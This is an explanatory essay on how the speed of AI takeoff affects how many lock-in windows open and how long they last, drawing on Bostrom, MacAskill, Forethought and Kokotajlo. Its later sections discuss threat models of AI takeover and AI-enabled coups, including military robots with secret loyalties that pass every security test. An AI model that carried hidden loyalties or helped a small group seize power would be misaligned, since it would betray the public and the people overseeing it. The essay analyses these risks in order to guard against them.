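# How the speed of AI takeoff changes the number and length of lock-in windows

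## What takeoff speed and lock-in windows are

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to superintelligence, or to a world that AI has transformed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all such work. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI.

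Takeoff speed matters partly because of lock-in. Once advanced AI exists, some arrangements may become very hard to change, such as who commands the armed forces or which values the most powerful institutions pursue. An arrangement's lock-in window is the period when deliberate action can still change it. A faster takeoff might shorten these windows or crowd many of them into the same few months. That depends partly on what "fast" means, and people have used the word in several ways.

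### Start, duration and smoothness

Forecasters call estimates of when AGI will arrive "timelines". In early 2026 these varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047. Takeoff speed is a separate quantity, which measures how long the passage from AGI to superintelligence takes once it has begun. Someone can consistently expect AGI in 2045 and superintelligence three weeks later, or AGI next year and superintelligence a generation after that.

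Whether takeoff is continuous is a separate question from how fast it is. Takeoff is continuous if capability passes through the intermediate levels in small steps, and discontinuous if it jumps over them. A continuous takeoff can still be quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Takeoff can also be slow and discontinuous. For example, AI might stall for fifteen years, leap ahead after one discovery and stall again, with many such jumps over a forty-year takeoff.

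Common usage blurs these distinctions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, popularised the phrase "slow takeoff" for a takeoff that was mainly smooth. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people hear "slow" as "takes longer". Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be shorter, because AI would contribute to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. A commenter gives an example of a takeoff that is smooth and short but starts late. Suppose scaling up one method is enough to reach superintelligence, which takes 10^34 computing operations, and the first AI to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. The two differ by only a factor of about three, so they might arrive a year apart, even if both are decades away.

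### Two yardsticks for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff by the clock. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, the clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom explains the speed with a simple equation:

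rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Acceleration is self-sustaining if this feedback is strong enough to keep progress speeding up without more people or computing power. The feedback from ordinary tools is far too weak for this. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company gains 0.05% of their time.

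A 2018 blog post by Christiano defines takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. In the wording of AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and, similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one). Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for fast cases, in which output doubled in *n* years without having earlier doubled in as few as 4*n*. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

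The two measures can give opposite answers about the same events. Suppose AI reached human level and then barely improved in quality for thirty years, while firms ran so many more copies that AI output grew fivefold each year. This takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's measure. If AI output simply adds to human output, and human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches about 33, because total output then rises from 133 to 267 in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.05, so the economy grew by only a third in the four years before the doubling began, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's test.

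A takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's. For example, AI well short of human level might spread through the economy and double output over four years, after which one system reaches human level and becomes superintelligent in a weekend.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that AI might advance gradually and still contribute little to output until it is about to transform the economy. A reply to the post, evidently from Christiano, puts the boundary between slow and fast takeoff in the simple additive case at roughly a tripling of AI output each year. If AI output grows by a factor *g* each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output divided by (*g* − 2). The economy is by then (*g* − 1)/(*g* − 2) times its size before AI, so it has already doubled only if *g* is 3 or less. The commenter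 raises their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but places almost all of it close to the boundary, where the classification may depend on how one values AI research against other intellectual work.

A label that can change with an accounting choice is a poor guide to how long anyone has to act. There are other measures, such as Ajeya Cotra's, which is based on physical technology. But calendar time is the natural measure for lock-in windows, because parliaments and courts need months or years to make decisions, whatever happens to output.

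### What lock-in means

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition, and so is a scattering of independent groups into space that permanently prevents worldwide coordination. *Value* lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

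In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this definition because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible, which is hard when the actors include machines that people built to disfavour the change. They acknowledge that their own definition has the drawback of covering both a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess and the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to changing its mind.

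"AGI and Lock-In" argues that AGI would make lock-in feasible by letting an institution store its goals, carry them out, and defend itself. The institution could store whole AI minds that understand a constitution or a religion in detail and can judge new cases, and digital error correction would keep the copies intact for millions of years. It could then hand its work to AI systems with those goals. Because learning might shift a system's values, the institution could restart an original copy to rule on hard questions, reset its workers often, or take a majority vote among systems with slightly different histories. If it had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could also spread its copies around the planet to survive disasters, and use loyal AI systems to watch any possible rival. The paper concludes that an institution backed by most of the world's powers could last for at least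 millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It presents the case for storage and defence as solid and the case for execution as less certain, because execution requires a solution to the alignment problem (how to control what AI systems do and aim at) and some sources of drift cannot be ruled out. The paper argues that lock-in is possible, but says little about how likely it is.

The philosopher Will MacAskill considers this the best available definition of lock-in but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but never do. The feature may also change over time. If the United States rather than China became the global hegemon after superintelligence, its government might change a great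 deal, but the early result would still matter to how the future went. There is also no clear line between a "significant" fall in uncertainty and a modest one. Persistent path-dependence covers effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good one should expect the future to be.

The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it affects whether lock-in can be dated. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and nobody could identify the day when that government's power locked in.

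### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill's book infers far too much from the durability of machines. Hanson separates two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or decentralised competition could gradually select the fittest values. The book's most dramatic claims concern a takeover, and Hanson argues that immortality is nowhere near enough to produce one. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change, and software "consistently rots" even though it never ages.

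So the argument depends on a power that keeps its values stable and then imposes them on everyone. Hanson sees only one scenario that might produce such a power, "foom", in which a single AI improves so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. He is sceptical of foom, and adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

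If Hanson is right, value lock-in by takeover is a danger only in the very fastest takeoffs, so a slow takeoff has no windows for it.

The best reply accepts the point about immortality but denies that foom is necessary. *AGI and Lock-in* attributes stability to resets, tests and votes among copies, which no firm or city has ever been able to apply to its staff. MacAskill's later essay describes several routes to lock-in that need neither conquest nor a single world power. One country could use AI to enforce its own constitution and keep a stable share of global power. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, provided each could verify the other's. If defence became far easier than attack, as MacAskill thinks plausible between star systems, whoever held territory first could keep it. Aliens are a weaker objection than they seem, because Finnveden, Riedel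 and Shulman already count values as locked in if they last only millions of years.

This reply answers the objection about conquest better than the one about drift. Nobody has yet run an institution of AI systems for even a decade, and Hanson's point that software rots is a fair warning about any system that has to keep learning. An institution could protect its values by halting philosophy and technology, but stagnation might leave it unable to survive for other reasons. The reply also doesn't answer Hanson's concern that a central power that people set up to keep moral debate open could itself end up fixing everyone's values.

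### Opening, closing and counting windows

A lock-in window opens when a feature could realistically become locked in and people can act on it. It closes when deliberate action can no longer do much to change the result. For example, the window for deciding who owns other star systems opens when settlement is close enough for rules about it to matter, and closes once settlers hold systems that nobody can take from them. This point of no return may come long before the outcome itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could define lock-in without saying who can act, but a window has to be open to someone. A general may still be able to change how military AI takes orders long after voters have lost the chance.

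Political scientists use a similar idea, the "critical juncture". Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short relative to the process those choices start, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one a year later. It is critical for a particular institution, so a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its type of regime unchanged. It also need not end in change, since an institution can come close to transformation and then return to its earlier state. These points all apply to lock-in windows. Capoccia and Kelemen's distinction between critical junctures and tipping points is harder to apply. In a tipping point, causes accumulate slowly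 until they pass a threshold, and choices are not especially powerful at any stage. Lock-in by small steps could resemble this, and its window would then be long and hard to see.

Counting windows therefore starts with a list of features. "Military power" could be one entry or twenty, so a total means little without the list, and a fair comparison of fast and slow takeoffs has to use the same list for both. A window's length is the calendar time between its opening and its closing. If it closes gradually, as with MacAskill's world government, someone has to pick a threshold, such as the date after which a determined effort would have less than a one-in-ten chance of success. The period when action is most useful may be shorter than the whole window. One commenter on Raemon's post prefers to measure from when senior government officials realize AGI is approaching to when AI systems could take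 over the world if they wanted to, because that is when unprecedented government action could matter.

The spacing of lock-in windows matters as well as their number and length. Suppose a government needs two years to deal with each window and can work on only one at a time. If three two-year windows open in 2030, 2033 and 2036, it can deal with all three. If they all open in 2030, it can deal with only one before they close. Windows that open too close together to handle separately form a single juncture, and people must handle them together. Whether windows are too close together depends on an institution's response time, which is the time it needs to notice a problem, decide and act.

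## How a growth rate sets the length and number of windows

A short calculation illustrates how the pace of AI progress affects the length of lock-in windows and the number of separate junctures they form. It is not a forecast, since it uses round numbers for the spacing of the thresholds, the growth rates and the response time, and nobody knows the true values.

### Four windows at a steady pace

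Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay on persistent path-dependence, lists several matters that might lock in, including institutions that AGI enforces, the design of new kinds of beings, lasting self-modification and the widespread settlement of space. Suppose each of these four becomes a live decision when AI capability reaches its own threshold, and each threshold is ten times the last. The window for one matter closes when capability reaches the next threshold, because by then the first movers have done things that nobody can undo.

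Smooth progress can cross a sharp threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, and a reaction that would have died out keeps growing instead.

If capability multiplies by *G* each year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by *G* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 10 gives the time between thresholds:

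window length in years = ln 10 ÷ ln *G*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If capability triples each year (*G* = 3), a window lasts about 25 months. At *G* = 30 it lasts 8 months, and at *G* = 10,000 it lasts 3 months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training computation grows close to 30-fold each year when improvements in methods are included.

Because a window's length depends on the logarithm of *G*, windows shrink much more slowly than growth rises. Halving a window requires squaring the growth rate. Going from 3 to 9 a year cuts the window from 25 months to under 13, and halving it again requires growth of 81 a year. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the same basic logic to estimate the length of takeoff. It first estimates how much AI capability has to increase, then simulates how quickly better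 software, better hardware and higher spending would produce that increase.

The spacing of the thresholds matters as much as the growth rate. If they were a thousandfold apart instead of tenfold, every window would be three times as long. Even spacing is also an assumption, because capability has no agreed unit. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Thresholds that are evenly spaced on one scale may be bunched on another. The dates on which AI crosses the thresholds determine the windows.

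### Adding a response time

Suppose a government has a response time of 12 months. That would be quick for a legislature, since major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The first juncture includes the first threshold and every threshold within the next 12 months. The next threshold after that starts a new juncture, and so on. At *G* = 3, the thresholds arrive in months 0, 25, 50 and 75, so there are four junctures. At *G* = 30, they arrive in months 0, 8, 16 and 24, which makes two junctures of two windows each. At *G* = 10,000, they arrive in months 0, 3, 6 and 9, so all four windows form a single juncture.

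Changing the response time changes the count:

| Growth per year | Window length | Junctures, 6-month response | Junctures, 12-month response | Junctures, 36-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 30× | 8 months | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000× | 3 months | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The number of junctures depends only on the ratio between the gap and the response time, so a government that can act in six months has as many at thirtyfold growth as one that takes a year has at threefold growth. Forethought makes the same point with a thought experiment about the twentieth century. If every historical process had run ten times faster, history would have taken the same course, only sooner. But if only technology had sped up, people would in effect have been awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

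Window length falls smoothly as growth rises, but the number of junctures falls in steps. With a 12-month response time, there are four junctures at any growth rate below 10, two from 10 up to 1,000, and one from 1,000 upwards. Going from 9 to 10 shortens each window by less than three weeks but halves the number of junctures, whereas going from 30 to 900 halves the length of each window and leaves the number unchanged. These sharp steps are partly an artefact of the rule, since no real government copes perfectly with a gap of twelve and a half months and fails at twelve. But a modest change in speed can still have a large effect on the number of junctures when the gap is already close to the response time, and it has almost none otherwise.

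The count also doesn't show whether a response arrives in time. At *G* = 30 a window lasts 8 months, and a government that starts work when it opens finishes four months after it closes, so the government would have to start before the threshold is reached. At *G* = 10,000 the fourth window closes in month 12, just as a response that began at the first threshold is complete. A juncture with several windows is therefore harder to handle than the same windows spread out, both because there is more work to do at once and because most of it has to happen before anyone has seen how the first decision turned out.

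### When growth accelerates

A constant growth rate is unlikely if AI does a rising share of AI research. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, this feedback would shorten the early stages of takeoff slightly and the late stages a great deal.

Suppose the gaps between thresholds halve each time, from 28 months to 14 to 7. The thresholds then arrive in months 0, 28, 42 and 49. Capability multiplies by about 2.7 a year during the first gap, 7 a year during the second and 52 a year during the third. This produces three junctures, because the first two windows each form their own and the last two share one. Steady growth over the same 49 months would have spaced the thresholds about 16 months apart and produced four junctures.

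The effect is much stronger with a longer list of matters. The next gaps are three and a half months, then less than two, then less than one, and all the remaining thresholds arrive within seven months of the fourth, however many there are. The fifth threshold joins the third juncture. The sixth starts a fourth juncture, which includes every later threshold. A government that had dealt successfully with the first two windows would have had more than two years for one and more than one year for the other, so the experience would have prepared it poorly for the later windows.

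*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes a compact version of the halving series, which has a long history. In this version, computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work. Once AI systems do the work, each doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take half as much calendar time. If the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

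Solomonoff (1985), an early AI researcher, had already put the idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the existing community of computer scientists halves the cost of computing every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of that community, counting both people and machines. The time to infinity then depends on spending. It is a little under five years if each year's spending would, at the starting price, buy machines equal to the whole human community, 11 years if it would buy a tenth as much, and about 22 years if it would buy a hundredth as much.

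The end of the process is nearly the same in all three cases. By Solomonoff's equations, the combined community is only about 11 or 12 times its original size one year before the infinity point. All growth beyond that comes in the last year, whether the run-up took five years or 22. A takeoff that is slow overall can therefore still have many windows close together at its end.

Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and Ord gives a specific reason to expect this. AI improves in cycles, such as the months needed to design and train a better model. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. An AI system might improve the software around it in seconds, but without changes to the model itself such gains would probably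 run out quickly. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the whole process could become arbitrarily fast, and finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle at a much faster exponential rate and eventually level off.

On that path the gaps stop halving. If they settled at three months, thresholds would keep arriving at that interval until progress levelled off, with five in each 12-month juncture. Each juncture would still hold far more than a government used to two-year gaps had ever handled, but the remaining decisions would not all fall together at the end.

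### When capability jumps

A floor on generation time also means that one release can cross several thresholds at once. If each new model takes six months to build, but successive models are 10, 100 and then 1,000 times better than their predecessors, the last one crosses three thresholds on the day it appears. Ord lists this among the dangers of AI that builds better AI, since larger leaps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of systems with intermediate abilities.

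Jumps in capability can merge windows even when average progress is slow. Suppose AI reaches the first threshold and stalls for 75 months, and then a single discovery multiplies capability by 1,000. Average growth is threefold a year, the same as in the slowest case above, but the last three thresholds arrive on the same day, so there are two junctures instead of four. By the strict rule for closing windows, two of those three windows have no length, because each closes the moment it opens. If the thresholds came in the order given earlier, the design of new beings and self-modification would be settled by default unless people had acted during the stall. A faster government would not help, because no government can act between thresholds that arrive together.

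Such a jump need not be large by historical standards. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrives, and counts only those of at least ten years. If the trend is threefold growth a year, a thousandfold jump arrives just over six years early, so AI Impacts would not count it. When progress is already fast, a jump can skip several windows and still equal only a few years of progress on the old trend.

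In practice, it may be hard to tell a jump from very rapid acceleration. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it. The difference hardly matters for counting junctures once the gaps are well below the response time. It matters more beforehand, because acceleration gives some warning as the gaps shrink, while a jump after a stall may give none.

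Takeoff speed mainly determines how long windows last. The number of windows depends on speed, response time and jumps together, so someone who knows only that takeoff will be fast can infer that the windows will be short, but not how many there will be.

### Windows that capability does not set

The analysis above applies to windows that capability both opens and closes, and it oversimplifies the timing even of those. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its effects on a particular domain grow, and notes that the effects depend much more on decisions about deployment. A company might have a system that could enforce a constitution for centuries, but years might pass before anyone adopts it. The window would then stay open long after AI had passed the next capability threshold.

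The calendar sets the length of other windows. Forethought points out that political terms usually last years, and that new treaties can take years to negotiate even with help from superintelligence. Faster AI progress puts more decisions inside a four-year term without shortening it. At threefold growth, a term that begins on the day of the first threshold ends just before the second window closes. At thirtyfold growth, all four windows close within 33 months, so one officeholder presides over all of them. The voters' chance to influence those decisions was the election, which took place before any of the windows opened.

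Windows can also depend on the gap between rivals. Forethought gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to share power whichever of them reaches superintelligence first. Both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. This window closes when the likely winner becomes clear, which could happen early in a slow takeoff or late in a fast one. Speed still matters somewhat, because faster growth turns a lead of a few months into a larger gap in capability.

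The four thresholds are also independent in the calculation, but real ones would not be. In another of Forethought's examples, legal rights for digital beings might reduce their incentive to seize power by force, but could also restrict the techniques developers use to align them. A government that settled the question of rights would therefore partly settle the question of control, even if the two thresholds were a decade apart. In that case the grouping rule would count two junctures, although they are closer to one.

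Decisions can change the growth rate too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes licensing requirements and mandatory evaluations as gates that developers must pass before further scaling is legally and politically possible, and suggests that a serious accident could lead to much stricter requirements. Suppose that at *G* = 30 a government required a 12-month pause for testing at every threshold. The gaps would lengthen from 8 months to 20, and the number of junctures would rise from two to four. But the government would need the rule ready by the first threshold. If it took 12 months after that to introduce the rule, the second threshold would already have passed.

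## The case that fast takeoff packs lock-in into months

Bostrom and MacAskill both think a fast takeoff could settle much of humanity's long-run future very quickly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the starker version. If takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, it may be over before anyone outside the project notices, and the result depends on preparations people had already made. If it lasts months or years, people can apply existing laws and security systems but don't have time to build new ones. Bostrom thought these cases together more likely than a takeoff lasting decades.

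A fast takeoff may both shorten lock-in windows and leave a single actor to decide what happens in all of them.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one some months behind the other. If capability multiplies by *G* each year, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is *G* raised to the power of the lead in years. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable if annual growth is threefold, and 100 times as capable if it is 10,000-fold.

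| Growth per year | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead | Value of a 12-month lead | Lead worth a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 50 months |
| 30× | 2.3 | 5.5 | 30 | 16 months |
| 10,000× | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 6 months |

The leader's advantage widens when growth accelerates, because the leader speeds up first. At a steady growth rate, the advantage stays the same however long the race lasts. Bostrom gives the example of a year-long takeoff, with nine months from human level to crossover (the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself) and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches crossover.

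In another of Bostrom's illustrations, a system's capability doubles every 18 months until crossover. The system then adds its own growing effort to that of its developers, and its capability grows a thousandfold within another 18 months. If a rival followed the same curve six months behind, the leader would be 1.3 times as capable as the rival at crossover, 2.3 times a year later, 8 times 17 months after crossover, and more than 250 times about a month after that. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and real growth would run into physical limits, but a rival could look close for most of a takeoff and still finish far behind.

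Leads of six months are ordinary in strategic technology. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union first achieved six strategic technologies. The gaps ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did.

A large enough lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, but the holder might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. The government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom gives several reasons for such restraint. Conquest would have killed an enormous number of people,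 and states rarely risk everything they have. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. These reasons weaken as the lead grows. An actor that could disarm every rival without killing anyone would have much less reason to hold back, and a superintelligent AI acting as a single agent would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

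A project's size matters as well as its capability. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the same reading group's guide to Bostrom's next chapter, one participant quotes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant thinks this threshold is too high, because controlling a small but crucial part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough. Christiano replies that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He accepts that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So a hundredfold lead might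 be more than enough for a government that already controls a fifth of the world's resources, even if it would be far too small for a start-up.

### Why the tools of lock-in might arrive together

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove each of the reasons why regimes and values have always changed: rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and new technology disrupts what they built. His argument does not depend on there being a single winner.

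The AI-enforced institutions described earlier could carry out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Rulers could also live much longer, or avoid death altogether. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. If a regime could design new citizens to approve of it, later generations would not disagree with it, and a dictator would not need to watch them. Even a democracy might do lasting damage by designing minds, because moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without fixed views. People might also edit their own minds to make a religious or political conviction permanent.

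Space settlement could then make the distribution of power permanent, if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects. Settlement may also take less energy than one might expect. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute.

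At the present pace of research, these inventions might be many decades apart, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring them much closer together. They estimate that a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double each year. Their model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, enough for more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would reduce this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

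A tenfold speed-up does not put everything into the same few months. Two inventions that would have come fifty years apart would come five years apart, and a government that can act in twelve months could still deal with them separately. The speed-up would have to be a hundredfold for them to come six months apart.

Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in fields such as drug development. Software-based tools like AI-enforced institutions and designed digital minds could therefore arrive close together, years before treatments that stop human ageing. But the early tools may matter most, because whoever controls an AI-enforced government can decide how people use the later ones.

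MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the long-run future to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. On that estimate, much about the long-run future would still be undecided in 2100.

### Why rulers would act at once

A technology that allows permanent rule causes lock-in only once somebody uses it, and MacAskill thinks the upheaval of a takeoff would give rulers a motive to do so. Within a few years they might face cheap engineered pathogens and highly persuasive new ideologies. Mass surveillance would help against both, and a government could sincerely defend it as protection from terrorism. Longer lives would strengthen the motive, since a ruler who expected to live for centuries would have far more to lose. Rulers would also have superintelligent advisers to explain how to stay in power.

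Rivalry between countries could make waiting dangerous. In one of Forethought's examples, a leading military power develops missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. If it expects its rivals to develop them too, it may feel pressure to strike before it loses the advantage.

Rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent with tools much weaker than AI. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, yet Catharism survived in Europe until about 1350. A ruler with a loyal AI police force might finish such a campaign much sooner.

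But upheaval also brings governments down, and it gives opportunities to reformers as well as autocrats. Bostrom suggests that a takeoff lasting months or years might allow more radical solutions than calmer times would. For example, workers who lost their jobs to AI might win a guaranteed income for every citizen. They would have as much reason to hurry as a dictator, because they would need to build that income into permanent institutions before their political strength faded. Upheaval therefore makes early attempts at lock-in likely, but gives little reason to expect any particular attempt to succeed. However, a ruler who gains only ten secure years might use them to gain more, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

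### How a small group could seize a state

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could weaken this check. Political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on. In Forethought's example, military robots might pass every security test and still answer to the company that made them. A few senior people could also keep exclusive access to superhuman AI help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. According to Forethought's summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and even established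 democracies are vulnerable.

Takeoff speed matters most for exclusive access. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. At threefold annual growth, the insiders' model is 1.3 times as capable as the one available to courts, journalists and the police. At 10,000-fold annual growth, it is ten times as capable. An ordinary period of testing before release would be enough to give insiders this advantage.

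The other two routes depend less on speed, and a slower takeoff might even help the plotters. An army might spend a decade buying robots with a hidden loyalty to the plotters, though auditors would also have a decade to find it. Replacing human staff also takes time, because governments have to buy machines and dismiss people. If takeoff lasted a few weeks, most soldiers would still be human when it ended.

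Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. If a government needed twelve months to arrange these purchases, it would have to start well before a three-month window opened.

A coup could also solve the problem of size that Christiano raised. A company far too small to defeat the rest of the world might take over the government of a great power, then combine that country's resources with its own lead in AI.

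### When a lead stops mattering

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead can be decisive even in a slow takeoff, so slowing AI down would not remove the danger. Following Christiano, he assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

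The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leading project could keep its lead by using everyone else's published discoveries and hiding its own.

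Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in that last step. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* separates a lead in ideas from a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is a year behind. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold and the leader still has only 100 secrets, the rival is about five weeks behind. The leader would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead. If both projects made all their own discoveries, the lead in time would stay constant, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its lead in time would shrink sharply.

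Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong. He still thought that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also reports that Christiano considers such an advantage plausible for a major country, but not for a company.

This correction also affects the case for fast takeoff. Bostrom's examples assume that the leader stays the same amount of time ahead of its rivals as progress accelerates, which is true only if rivals learn little from each other. That assumption may become more realistic as takeoff proceeds, because a company whose AI systems do most of its research depends less on what others publish.

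One test of whether takeoff is slow enough is whether the leader would have a whole lock-in window to itself. If each threshold is ten times the last, as in the earlier calculation, a six-month lead covers a whole window once growth passes a hundredfold a year. But a lead as long as the one the United States had with the atomic bomb would cover a whole window even at threefold growth. A slow takeoff therefore protects against lock-in only if rivals can catch up.

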